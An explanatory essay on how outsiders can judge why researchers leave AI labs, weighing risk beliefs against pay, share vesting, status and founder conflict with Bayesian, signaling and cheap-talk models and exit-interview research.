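# Why people leave AI labs: telling beliefs about AI risk apart from pay, status and founder conflict

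## What can make someone leave an AI lab, and why the reason is hard to see

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The next day, Andrew Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving Meta. He had earlier turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion, then joined months later on undisclosed pay (凤凰网科技, *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta*, 2026, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting).

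People soon offered competing explanations for both exits. Ynetnews reported in *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* that some people took Coxon's warning at face value while others suspected personal motives. It also reported that observers speculated that Tulloch was either founding a company or moving to Anthropic.

The disagreement matters because outsiders treat departures as evidence of what insiders believe. Staff at these companies see unreleased models, internal test results and how managers respond to bad news, and almost nobody else does. Axios made this inference when it counted Coxon among several people who had seen AI's "peak capabilities up close" and come away warning of the end of humanity. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes an entry for the resignation,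 *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. Treating departures as evidence in this way assumes that people left because of their beliefs. If a researcher left for a better-paid job, the departure is poor evidence of what insiders fear, whatever the farewell post contained.

Whether someone leaves an AI lab over money or out of sincere concern, their warning about the danger may be right or wrong.

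### Four families of motive

Risk belief is a person's view of how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophic harm, and of whether their employer is handling that danger acceptably. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's post in a reply. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he had not resigned. A high estimate of the danger is therefore not enough to make someone leave. The person usually also has to think that the employer or the industry is handling it badly, or that staying does no good. A likely sign of this motive is that the person stops building advanced AI altogether, even though a competitor would pay for the same work.

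Pay and liquidity, the ease of turning shares into cash, are another group of reasons to leave. Some researchers change employers to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and some expect their skills to be worth less once AI systems do more of the research. One unnamed source in the article says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about recruits who come for the money. The timing might reveal this motive, if an employee leaves soon after gaining full ownership of a block of shares or getting a chance to sell.

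Someone may leave a lab for more status or influence, which includes standing among peers, a say over what the company builds, and access to the computing power needed for large experiments. A recruiter described the movement between labs to Axios as partly money and "some ego about changing the world". A sign of this motive would be a new job with the same kind of work but a bigger title, team or computing budget.

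The last group of reasons includes founder conflict, which is a dispute among an organisation's leaders over control, credit or trust, and the ambition to found one's own company. Several senior people leaving at once, with a new company appearing soon afterwards, would suggest a reason of this kind. 凤凰网科技 reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior researchers to found an AI start-up. Their departure fits ambition, but it would look much the same from outside if a quarrel had caused it.

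People also leave jobs for reasons outside these categories. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she had co-founded, she said that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. According to Axios, a report that she was rejoining OpenAI came days later. Her health and the appeal of the new job could both be real reasons for her leaving.

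Some moral objections are easy to confuse with beliefs about AI risk. A researcher might resign because the employer has started selling advertising inside its chatbot or signed a contract with a military. Such objections can be serious, and acting on them can require a large sacrifice, but a person can hold them while thinking an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Objections to military contracts are harder to classify. They reflect beliefs about AI risk if the person thinks giving AI to armed forces makes a catastrophe more likely, but not if the person simply refuses weapons work of any kind.

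Real resignation letters can be even harder to classify. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's safeguards head, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter that cited both AI and "a whole series of interconnected crises unfolding in this very moment". The wording supports a broad explanation, in which the danger from AI was one of several worries, though many commentators suggested that compromises on safety had prompted him to leave.

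### Mixed motives and the deciding motive

Most people who leave a job have more than one reason, so asking whether they left out of fear or for money often presents a false choice. It is better to ask, for each motive, whether the person would have stayed without it. If so, it is a deciding motive.

To illustrate the test, suppose that a researcher called Ines would quit her job only if her reasons for leaving added up to at least 10 on some private scale. She thinks her employer is rushing its safety tests, which has a weight of 6, and a friend asks her to co-found a company, which has a weight of 7. Neither reason alone would make her quit, but together they come to 13, so she resigns. Both are deciding motives, because she would have stayed if either had been missing. Ines can therefore truthfully write that she would still be there but for the safety problem, even though a former colleague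 would also be right to say that she would never have left without the start-up.

The test also gives an odd result when each reason is enough by itself. If the weights were 11 and 12, Ines would still leave with either reason removed, so by the test neither was a deciding motive. In a case like that, it is better to accept that her exit had two sufficient causes than to look for the real one.

People can't put exact numbers on their motives, and Ines may not know how much each of hers mattered. She may sincerely remember the safety tests as her only reason for leaving because that is the reason she has given most often.

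### How AI labs pay in shares

Much of the argument about motive is about money, and much of the pay at AI labs is in company shares. A new employee typically receives a salary and a grant, which is a promise of shares or of the right to buy them at a fixed price. The employee earns the grant over time, a process called vesting. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, the minimum time an employee must work before any of the grant vests.

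An employee might be granted 4,800 shares that vest over four years at 100 a month, with a 12-month cliff. If they leave after 11 months, they get nothing. At 12 months, 1,200 shares vest, and another 100 vest each month after that. If they leave after two years, they keep 2,400 shares and give up the other 2,400.

Vesting cliffs differ between companies and change from year to year. Twelve months was the industry standard when OpenAI shortened its cliff to six in April 2025, and that December it told staff that it was ending the six-month requirement too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had shortened its cliff in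 the summer of 2025, much as OpenAI did in April. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's cliff was six months in September 2026. Someone who leaves after five months can therefore lose the whole grant at one lab and only part of it at another.

Employees of a private company have no open market for their vested shares, so they depend on a liquidity event, an occasion on which they can turn shares into money. In one kind, the company arranges a sale in which it or investors buy shares from staff. In OpenAI's sale of October 2025, about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part.

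OpenAI changed the arrangement in 2026. By August it had itself bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to unnamed sources cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Who is allowed to sell affects how to interpret the date of a departure. If a sale is open only to current staff, an unhappy researcher has a strong reason to wait for it, so a departure the week after may reflect a year-old worry. That reason is much weaker if former staff can sell too.

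Employees do not always sell their shares when they can. 金融界 also noted that an Anthropic share sale earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some staff expected to make more after a listing. Even so, in June 2026 *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion.

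The other main liquidity event is a stock market listing, after which anyone can buy the shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with an offering price of $83 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though the average doesn't show the gap between early employees and recent hires.

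Even then, employees usually can't sell most of their shares for a while, because before a listing they agree to a temporary ban on sales, called a lock-up. This is separate from vesting, and the model prospectus text in *Shares eligible for future sale*, from the American law firm Cooley, makes the sale of staff shares subject to both. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. On the first day of trading, current and former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 10% of what the group held, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares can be sold 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. The rest follow in batches after each earnings report over about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at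 $88.30, so an employee's wealth on paper can differ a good deal from the cash they receive when they are eventually able to sell.

Money can also make an exit possible without being the reason for it. A researcher who has worried about AI risk for two years and then sells $8 million of shares can afford to quit over it. The sale might pass the deciding-motive test, because she would have stayed without it, but nobody would say she left for the money.

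### What outsiders cannot see

The deciding-motive test depends on whether the same person would still have left the same company if one reason were removed, which no outsider can observe. Outsiders get a date, usually a next employer, perhaps a public statement and sometimes a rough idea of the shares involved. The date can mislead. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch had been delaying his exit until Meta launched a new family of models and its Muse assistant, so he had decided to leave before his departure was announced.

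A person's job is another clue to why they left, but an ambiguous one. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more, while safety researchers try to make them controllable and predictable and to find out where they are dangerous. Coxon did capabilities work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a vast body of data. Hubinger's field is alignment, a branch of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

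Plenty of work at AI labs is both safety and capabilities research. Paul Christiano, an early safety researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The same method helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. You also can't infer someone's motives from which kind of research they do. A safety researcher who joined because of beliefs about AI risk may still leave over a job title, and a capabilities researcher may come to fear what they are building.

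Contracts can also hide a leaver's reasons. In a non-disparagement agreement, a leaver promises not to criticise the former employer, often in return for severance pay or some other benefit. It is broader than a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, because it can forbid even true criticism based on public facts. Outsiders may not know who has signed one, so a leaver who thanks the team and mentions a new chapter may have had no complaint, or may have agreed to keep quiet about a serious one.

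## How an observer can reason from an act to a motive

Outsiders cannot rerun a resignation with one motive removed, so they have to work backwards from what the person did. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how far new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, which is a probability of 20%. In this form the rule is a multiplication:

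odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the evidence looks.

Suppose a researcher, Marta, resigns from an AI lab. The hypothesis is that her beliefs about AI risk were a deciding motive, and the alternative is that she would have left anyway. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

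Before learning anything about Marta, an observer thinks that beliefs about AI risk are a deciding motive in one resignation out of five, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer then learns that she published a warning about AI, gave up shares she could have kept by waiting a few months, and took a job at a rival lab. The table shows how common each fact might be among people who had this deciding motive and among other leavers, and how each fact changes the estimate.

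| Evidence | Leavers for whom risk belief was a deciding motive | Other leavers | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Public warning | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Forfeited shares | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Job at a rival | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 3 to 8 | 27% |

The evidence from the new job nearly cancels the evidence from the warning and the sacrifice, so the observer's estimate ends up a little higher than it started. An observer who started at even odds would end at 3 to 2, or 60%. Two people can therefore interpret every piece of evidence about Marta the same way and still disagree about why she left, because they started with different views of why people leave AI labs.

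Silence is also evidence of motive, though usually weak. On these numbers, 40% of people who leave because of their beliefs about AI risk say nothing in public, compared with 70% of people who leave for other reasons. The ratio is about 0.57, so silence alone would lower the probability that Marta left because of such beliefs from 20% to 12.5%. If a non-disparagement agreement would have kept her quiet whatever her motive, the ratio is 1 and her silence doesn't change the probability.

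### When the pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the facts are independent within each group of leavers, which is seldom true of real departures. Among people who left because of their beliefs about AI risk, for instance, those who forfeited shares would have to be no more likely than the rest to join a rival.

A rival lab can pay a recruit to make up for lost shares. Suppose that, as a result, 20% of the leavers who join a rival forfeit shares, whatever their motive. Once the observer knows that Marta joined a rival, the forfeiture has a ratio of 1 and no longer affects the odds. They become 1/4 × 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 8, and the probability is 11% instead of 27%.

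Warnings and forfeitures can also overlap as evidence. Someone who has given up her shares has less to lose by criticising the company, so she may speak out even if something else made her leave. Suppose that Marta did not join a rival, and that among people who forfeit shares, 75% of those moved by risk belief publish a warning, as do 60% of the others. The warning then has a ratio of only 1.25, and the probability that risk belief moved Marta is 48%, rather than the 60% that simple multiplication gave.

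Overlap can also raise the probability that a leaver is sincere. If Marta warned that her employer tests its models less carefully than the rival does, joining the rival is consistent with her warning. Perhaps 30% of the sincere people who give that warning join the rival, compared with 40% of the insincere people who give it. The ratio for the job then rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the final probability that she is sincere is 53%.

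So each ratio has to compare the two explanations given everything the observer has already counted. This is hard to do, and if an observer lists five suspicious facts about a leaver, four of them may be consequences of the fifth.

### Cheap talk

Someone who left for money can write the same farewell post as someone who left out of fear of AI risk. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false.

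*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such statements can convey. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by acting differently, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

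A small example shows why the ranges appear. Suppose a leaver's worry about AI is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Readers want to estimate it accurately, but the leaver wants them to overestimate it by 10 points, perhaps because he is raising money for a safety organisation. If readers believed whatever exact number he gave, he would add 10 to the true one. Readers would learn to subtract 10, he would add more, and exact numbers would become uninformative.

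A cruder code can still work. Leavers below 30 call themselves "concerned", and readers take that to mean about 15, the middle of the range. Leavers above 30 call themselves "terrified", and readers take that to mean about 65. Someone at exactly 30 would like readers to think 40. Since 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, he has no reason to prefer either word. Everyone below him does better with the milder word and everyone above him with the stronger one, so nobody gains by switching words.

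In this example the cutoff is 50 minus twice the exaggeration that the leaver wants. If he wants 25 points or more, the cutoff reaches zero, everyone says "terrified" and readers learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version, in which readers can learn more in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. How much readers can learn from an exit statement therefore depends partly on how much the speaker would gain if people overrated his fear. A researcher who retires to the countryside would gain little, but one who is asking donors for money would gain more, so readers should expect less detail from his words even if he is entirely honest.

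A public warning in an exit statement can, however, lose someone a later job or start a legal dispute, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds that dislike to the theory, so even an unsupported statement can be some evidence. The paper also describes an older line of work, begun by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie because listeners can check what they say. A leaver who publishes an internal memo is closer to that situation than one who describes his state of mind.

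The cheap-talk model also has a sender who knows the truth exactly. Someone who is unsure why she left, as Ines might be, cannot tell an observer her true motives, however honest she is.

### Costly signals

If it is easy to claim a motive, observers can look at what the leaver gave up. The classic account of why a sacrifice can be informative comes from hiring. Applicants differ in how productive they are, and an employer finds out only some time after hiring them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when education could reveal the difference before hiring. In his example it can do so even though it makes no one more productive.

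In the example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and costs the more productive ones half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, so the employers' belief about education turns out to be correct.

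This result depends on education costing the two groups different amounts. If it cost both the same, however high the cost, they would make the same choice, and an employer could infer nothing about productivity from a degree. Spence called the difference in costs a "critical assumption".

This reasoning needs a slight change when the act is leaving a lab. Two people with the same grant of shares lose the same number of shares whatever they believe, so the difference between them has to come from what they get in return. Let C be the cost of leaving, and let B be what a leaver gains if people believe she left over AI risk, including praise, invitations, donations and job offers. Let V be the value to a sincere person of no longer helping to build something she thinks is dangerous, which is zero for an insincere person.

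The insincere person gains B and pays C, so she stays if C is greater than B. The sincere person gains B + V and pays C, so she leaves if C is less than B + V. An exit separates the two when both conditions hold:

B < C < B + V

Suppose B is worth $1 million and V $4 million. If leaving costs $500,000, both people leave and their exits look the same. If it costs $3 million, only the sincere person leaves, and an observer who knew all three amounts could be sure she was sincere. If it costs $6 million, neither leaves. Staying at a lab is therefore weak evidence that someone is unworried, particularly when the shares are worth a lot.

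An act's value as evidence of motive depends on its net cost. Suppose a trading firm offers both the sincere and the insincere person a package worth $3 million more than their current one, before counting the forfeited shares. The insincere person now gains $4 million by leaving with a warning, so a $3 million forfeiture no longer stops her. Only a forfeiture between $4 million and $8 million now separates the two. The sincere person has less reason to accept an offer from a rival lab, since she would be returning to the work she objects to, unless she thinks the rival handles the danger better.

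Spence's example allows any requirement between 1 and 2, and which one applies depends only on what employers expect. A higher requirement makes the productive workers worse off without giving employers any more information. Similarly, the public could come to expect leavers to give up $4.9 million before it believes them, even though $1.1 million would separate the two people just as well. Sincere leavers would then lose more money without the public learning anything more.

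#### Where the condition breaks down

Applying this to a real departure is much harder, first because C is hard to estimate. Outsiders rarely know how many shares someone held, when the next block would have vested, or what a new employer paid to replace those shares. Even an exact dollar figure can mislead. Giving up $3 million would mean much less to one of the OpenAI employees who had already sold $30 million of shares than to a recent hire. Spence also included time and psychological costs in signaling costs, and a researcher who loses her friends, her daily work and her access to the best models may give up a great deal that news reports never mention.

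B is no easier to observe. Reputation is a reward, and it can bring in money years later, when a former researcher raises funds for a start-up or a charity. A person who forfeits $2 million in a well-publicised exit can gain more than she loses. She may also expect a benefit that never arrives, and then her choice will look like pure sacrifice even though she meant it as an investment.

In Spence's model, employers hire people, see how well they work and adjust what they infer from a degree. The public can't correct its inferences about resignations this way, because nobody later reveals a leaver's real motive, so a wrong belief about what sacrifices prove can last indefinitely.

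V may have nothing to do with AI risk. A researcher might value leaving at $4 million because she despises the chief executive, objects to selling weapons or badly wants to run her own company. Any of these reasons could lead her to leave at a cost of $3 million, which would deter someone who only wanted attention. Giving up the money would show that she felt strongly about something, but not that it was AI risk. Spence made a related point about education, which he thought might also signal status.

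### When a good deed also pays

The separation condition divides people into two types, but most leavers care somewhat about the danger and somewhat about money and reputation. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models such mixed motives in acts such as giving blood, volunteering and donating to charity, which require some sacrifice and mainly benefit others. Resigning on principle is also such an act, at least to the person who resigns.

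In the model, people differ in how much they care about the cause and how much they value money, and others can't observe either. People also want others to think they are public-spirited and not greedy. How much each person does for the cause depends on the sum of three motives: concern for the cause itself (intrinsic), the material reward (extrinsic) and the effect on their image (reputational). Observers can work out only this sum from what the person does.

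Their best estimate of someone's concern for the cause is a weighted average. One part is the average concern in the population, which is what they would have guessed before the act. The other is the concern that the act suggests after they subtract the pull that money and reputation have on an average person. When concern for the cause and love of money vary independently of each other, the weight on the act is

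ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y²σ_y² / σ_a²)

Here y is the reward for the act, σ_a measures how much concern for the cause varies between people, and σ_y measures how much the value they place on money varies.

Suppose that the two spreads are equal, that average concern is 50, and that the act, after the subtraction, points to a concern of 80. With no reward, y is 0 and the weight is 1, so observers rely entirely on the act and estimate 80. With a reward of 1, the weight is 1/2 and the estimate is 65. With a large reward of 3, the weight is 1/10 and the estimate is 53, close to the 50 they would guess for a stranger. These units belong to the model, and nobody can translate a reward of 3 into dollars of Anthropic shares.

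The weight falls because the reward attracts people who care mainly about money, and observers cannot tell them apart from people who care about the cause. Psychologists call this doubt the overjustification effect. The doubt grows when people differ widely in how much they value money. If that spread is twice as large as the spread in concern, even a reward of 1 cuts the weight to 1/5.

Because the formula squares the reward, a penalty reduces the weight as much as a reward of the same size. A researcher who leaves at a loss of 3 also gets a weight of 1/10. Sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity than people usually assume, because somebody who gives up a fortune might care intensely about AI risk or might care very little about money. Bénabou and Tirole note that showing little need for money can be a sign of wealth. The sacrifice can still raise the estimate of the researcher's concern,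 because the observer adds back the loss that would have deterred an average person, but the increase is smaller than the size of the loss suggests.

Publicity has a similar effect. People differ in how much they care about their image, and the more visible an act is, the more those differences influence who performs it. This adds another term to the formula's denominator. If image concerns create as much variation in behaviour as concern for the cause does, the weight is 1/2 even when no money is involved. A resignation known only to a few colleagues is therefore better evidence of concern for the cause than an otherwise identical one reported in the national press, but outsiders almost never hear about it.

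One experiment that Bénabou and Tirole discuss suggests that people anticipate these judgements. The economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. The share fell to 30% when the researchers offered about $7, and returned to 53% when the women could give the money to a cancer charity. Among the men, 28% agreed without payment, 37% with payment and 33% with the charity option. Bénabou and Tirole attribute the difference to the women caring more about appearing compassionate. The sums were very small, so the experiment is only a loose guide to how people behave with millions at stake.

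A researcher who keeps her vested shares gives observers little reason to think she is insincere. Bénabou and Tirole found that conspicuously refusing money may not make someone look sincere, because observers may suspect that she cares mostly about appearances. In one version of their model, nobody turns the reward down, even though everyone would see the refusal.

Their formula works only if the observer knows the reward, and for lab departures the reward is often secret. It also assumes that everyone agrees which act is the good deed, but people worried about AI disagree about this. Some think a conscientious researcher should resign, while others, like Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, stay and work on making the technology safer. The reputational pressure on an employee depends on whether her friends would admire her for leaving or call it desertion, and an outsider may not know which.

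The model can also apply when the audience is the person herself. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember their actions more easily than their motives, and so partly infer what kind of person they are from what they did. A researcher who resigned for a mixture of reasons may conclude a year later that she must have cared deeply about AI risk, since she gave up so much. She would be sincere, but she would be relying on the same uncertain inference as everyone else.

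### Competing causes and obstacles

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described how ordinary people make such judgements without formulas. Under his discounting principle, people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another plausible cause is present. For example, they would be less sure that a researcher left a lab out of fear if they learned that she had a lucrative job waiting. Under his augmentation principle, people give more weight to a cause when the person had to overcome an obstacle to act, so they would be more sure that she left out of fear if she gave up valuable shares to do so.

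Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) reviewed the research on discounting in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, which gives the example of a wet lawn. A homeowner sees wet grass and concludes that his new sprinklers worked, then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less sure. The rain is enough to explain the wet grass, although it didn't stop the sprinklers from running.

The same reasoning applies to resignations, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of researchers are worried enough about AI risk to quit over it, and 30% have an outside offer good enough to make them quit. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and nobody leaves for any other reason. Then 44% of researchers leave, and 45% of those who leave are worried enough to quit. If an observer learns that a particular leaver had such an offer, the probability that she was also worried enough to quit falls from 45%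 to 20%, the same as for any researcher. The offer alone was enough to make her leave, so her leaving is no longer evidence of worry. The observer has reason to go below 20% only if people with good offers tend to be less worried than others. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a fall back to the starting probability "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting".

A start-up or a large pay offer can mean that a resignation is no longer evidence of worry about AI risk, but it does not show that the person was unworried. Cynical readings of departures often go too far by assuming that it does. Other evidence of her views, such as memos she wrote before the offer arrived, still counts.

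Discounting can also be the wrong inference. Ines would not have quit without both her safety concerns and her friend's start-up. An observer who knew this and then heard about the start-up would become certain of her safety concerns rather than less confident about them, because the start-up alone could not have made her quit. Khemlani and Oppenheimer, drawing on work by the psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, list four things that determine how much discounting is reasonable: how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. For most lab departures, an outsider could only guess at any of these.

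An observer can doubt whether a cause was present, or doubt how much it contributed. For example, an observer can be sure that a leaver was as worried about AI as Hubinger, who stayed, and still doubt that the worry was a deciding motive.

People do not always discount one motive when they see another. The psychologist John McClure argued in a 1998 review that the effect is less common than researchers had assumed, and that the design of some experiments had produced it. Participants in those experiments had to explain behaviour on a single scale from the person to the situation, so they could give more weight to one only by giving less to the other. Many of the effects disappeared when researchers removed that constraint. Readers face the same kind of scale when a headline asks whether someone quit over safety or money.

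Discounting can be self-serving too. Khemlani and Oppenheimer give the example of academics who blame a harsh review on the reviewer's attachment to a competing theory, which spares them from asking whether their paper was bad. Managers at an AI lab have a similar incentive to attribute a former colleague's warning to a grudge or a new employer. They may be right, since they often know about grudges that outsiders don't, but they would be tempted to give that explanation even if it were wrong.

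Augmentation resembles the separation condition without the algebra. Its appeal is partly explained by an earlier theory from the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis, who argued that unattractive behaviour reveals more than attractive behaviour because fewer explanations fit it. A student might write an essay for many reasons, but one who stays up all night to finish it probably has a deadline. Similarly, a researcher could have almost any motive for leaving for a better-paid job, but she must have a strong one if she leaves with no job two weeks before her shares vest.

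An observer who knows what someone gave up by leaving can judge how strong her reasons were in total, but not what they were. If Ines had also stood to lose some shares, she might have needed reasons adding up to 12 instead of 10, and she would still have left if hers added up to 13. An observer who knew about the shares could conclude that her reasons added up to at least 12, but not how much came from the safety concern and how much from the start-up. A researcher who gives up $3 million because she cannot stand her chief executive shows as much conviction as one who gives it up because she fears human extinction. To tell them apart, an observer would need a fact that differs between the two, such as whether each would do the same work for a different boss.

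## What leavers say, and who gains from how they say it

Many employers hold exit interviews to ask departing staff why they are leaving. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have tested those answers, usually by asking the same people again after they had left. They studied ordinary workplaces rather than AI labs, but their results give a rough idea of how far to trust the reasons people give when they leave.

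### Reasons at the exit and reasons later

*A Diversity Exit Interview/Survey for the Military* (Knouse, 2001) reviews the main studies of exit interviews. In 1969 Lefkowitz and Katz compared what people leaving a manufacturer of women's clothing said in exit interviews with what they said in a later follow-up, and the answers differed for 59% of them. The most accurate answers came from people whose reasons had nothing to do with the company, such as a pregnancy or a spouse's job in another town.

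In 1985 Zarandona and Camuso telephoned former employees 18 months after their exit interviews and found that their answers had changed significantly. They reasoned that former employees had no motive to hide anything, so the exit interview answers must have been the distorted ones.

John Hinrichs, an industrial psychologist working in the 1970s, compared three ways of asking professional staff why they had resigned: exit interviews by company managers, questionnaires that the personnel department mailed out afterwards, and interviews by an outside consultant. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) reports that, over three successive years, the mix of reasons managers heard did not correlate significantly with the mix in the questionnaires.

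Feinberg and Jeppeson examined exit interviews in retailing in 2000. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, by König, Richter and Isak, lists that study among those that found distorted answers.

People can change their answer without having lied. Suppose every leaver has two equally important reasons and mentions one at random each time someone asks. Half of them would give a different answer the second time, or two-thirds if they had three reasons each. The 59% at the clothing manufacturer lies between those figures, so it can't show on its own whether people were dishonest or just gave an incomplete answer. Zarandona and Camuso's inference has a similar weakness, because people can reinterpret a decision over 18 months, and a former employee may still want a reference.

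A consistent change in the reasons people give at the exit and later would be better evidence of distortion. If people picked among their true reasons at random, they would give each reason about as often both times. *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (Campion, 1991) can be used to check for a consistent change, although it compares the employer's records with what leavers said afterwards. Campion studied people who left a university in 1987. For 278 of them, he had the official personnel form, filled in by the supervisor, and later questionnaires from both the supervisor and the leaver. The table shows each reason as a share of all the reasons in that source.

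| Reason for leaving | Personnel files | Supervisors, later | Leavers, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Moving away | 15.0% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Dissatisfaction with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Dissatisfaction with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

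Leavers mentioned dissatisfaction with a supervisor about 44 times, but it appeared only once in the files and once in the supervisors' questionnaires. Campion thought the gap was partly due to the form, because some reasons required a written explanation and busy supervisors seem to have avoided those. The form can't be the whole explanation, because supervisors also left themselves out of a questionnaire that had no such requirement.

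The official reason was more often incomplete than false. It matched at least one of the leaver's own reasons in 71% of cases. But leavers gave 1.67 reasons on average and the form had room for only one, so the two accounts matched completely in only 37% of cases. If exits from AI labs are similar, the stated reason is usually real but probably leaves something out, most likely a complaint about a particular person.

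Campion's leavers may have held back too. The questionnaire was not anonymous, the university's own personnel department sponsored the study, and about 60% of recipients responded. The share of people who left because of a supervisor could therefore be higher than the table shows.

### Why people hold back

Johns, in *Exit Interviews*, sat in on the exit interviews of ten editorial staff at a Sydney publisher and then interviewed them separately. All ten were careful to leave on good terms. One hoped his manager would give him a reference and wasn't going to jeopardise that, and another thought she might want to come back. All of them worried that their comments could hurt colleagues who were staying. Johns worked in the publisher's human resources department, which may have made them more guarded with her as well. Even so, seven of the ten thought the exit interview was an effective way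 to voice complaints.

Giacalone and his co-authors asked 99 workers to rate twelve aspects of their jobs, and then to rate from 1 to 5 how fully they would express those feelings in an exit interview. People with a favourable view of their immediate supervisor averaged 4.26, and those with a less favourable view averaged 3.48. The difference over pay was small enough to be due to chance. Managers who thought well of upper management averaged 4.50 on that topic and those who did not averaged 3.25, while among other staff there was hardly any difference. The workers were only predicting what they would say in an imaginary interview, but if senior researchers at AI labs resemble those managers, the ones with the lowest opinion of the leadership will be the least open about it in exit interviews.

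What leavers say also depends on who is asking. In another survey of 99 workers, Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, asked people to imagine that they had resigned, and varied whether they liked the company and whether they liked and trusted the personnel manager interviewing them. Liking and trusting the manager made people significantly more willing to discuss eight of the twelve topics, while liking the company made a significant difference to one. A researcher leaving an AI lab might therefore give a bland explanation to human resources and a damning one to a friend or a trusted reporter without making up either.

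Leavers can also distort their accounts by making them too negative. Knouse, who had worked on the subject with Giacalone for years, describes leavers who feel wronged and supply mostly negative information, or who use the interview to get even with enemies. But resentment can also make people candid, as fair treatment can. Knouse thought that people who felt badly treated might open up more to an outsider, while those who felt well treated could talk to someone inside the company.

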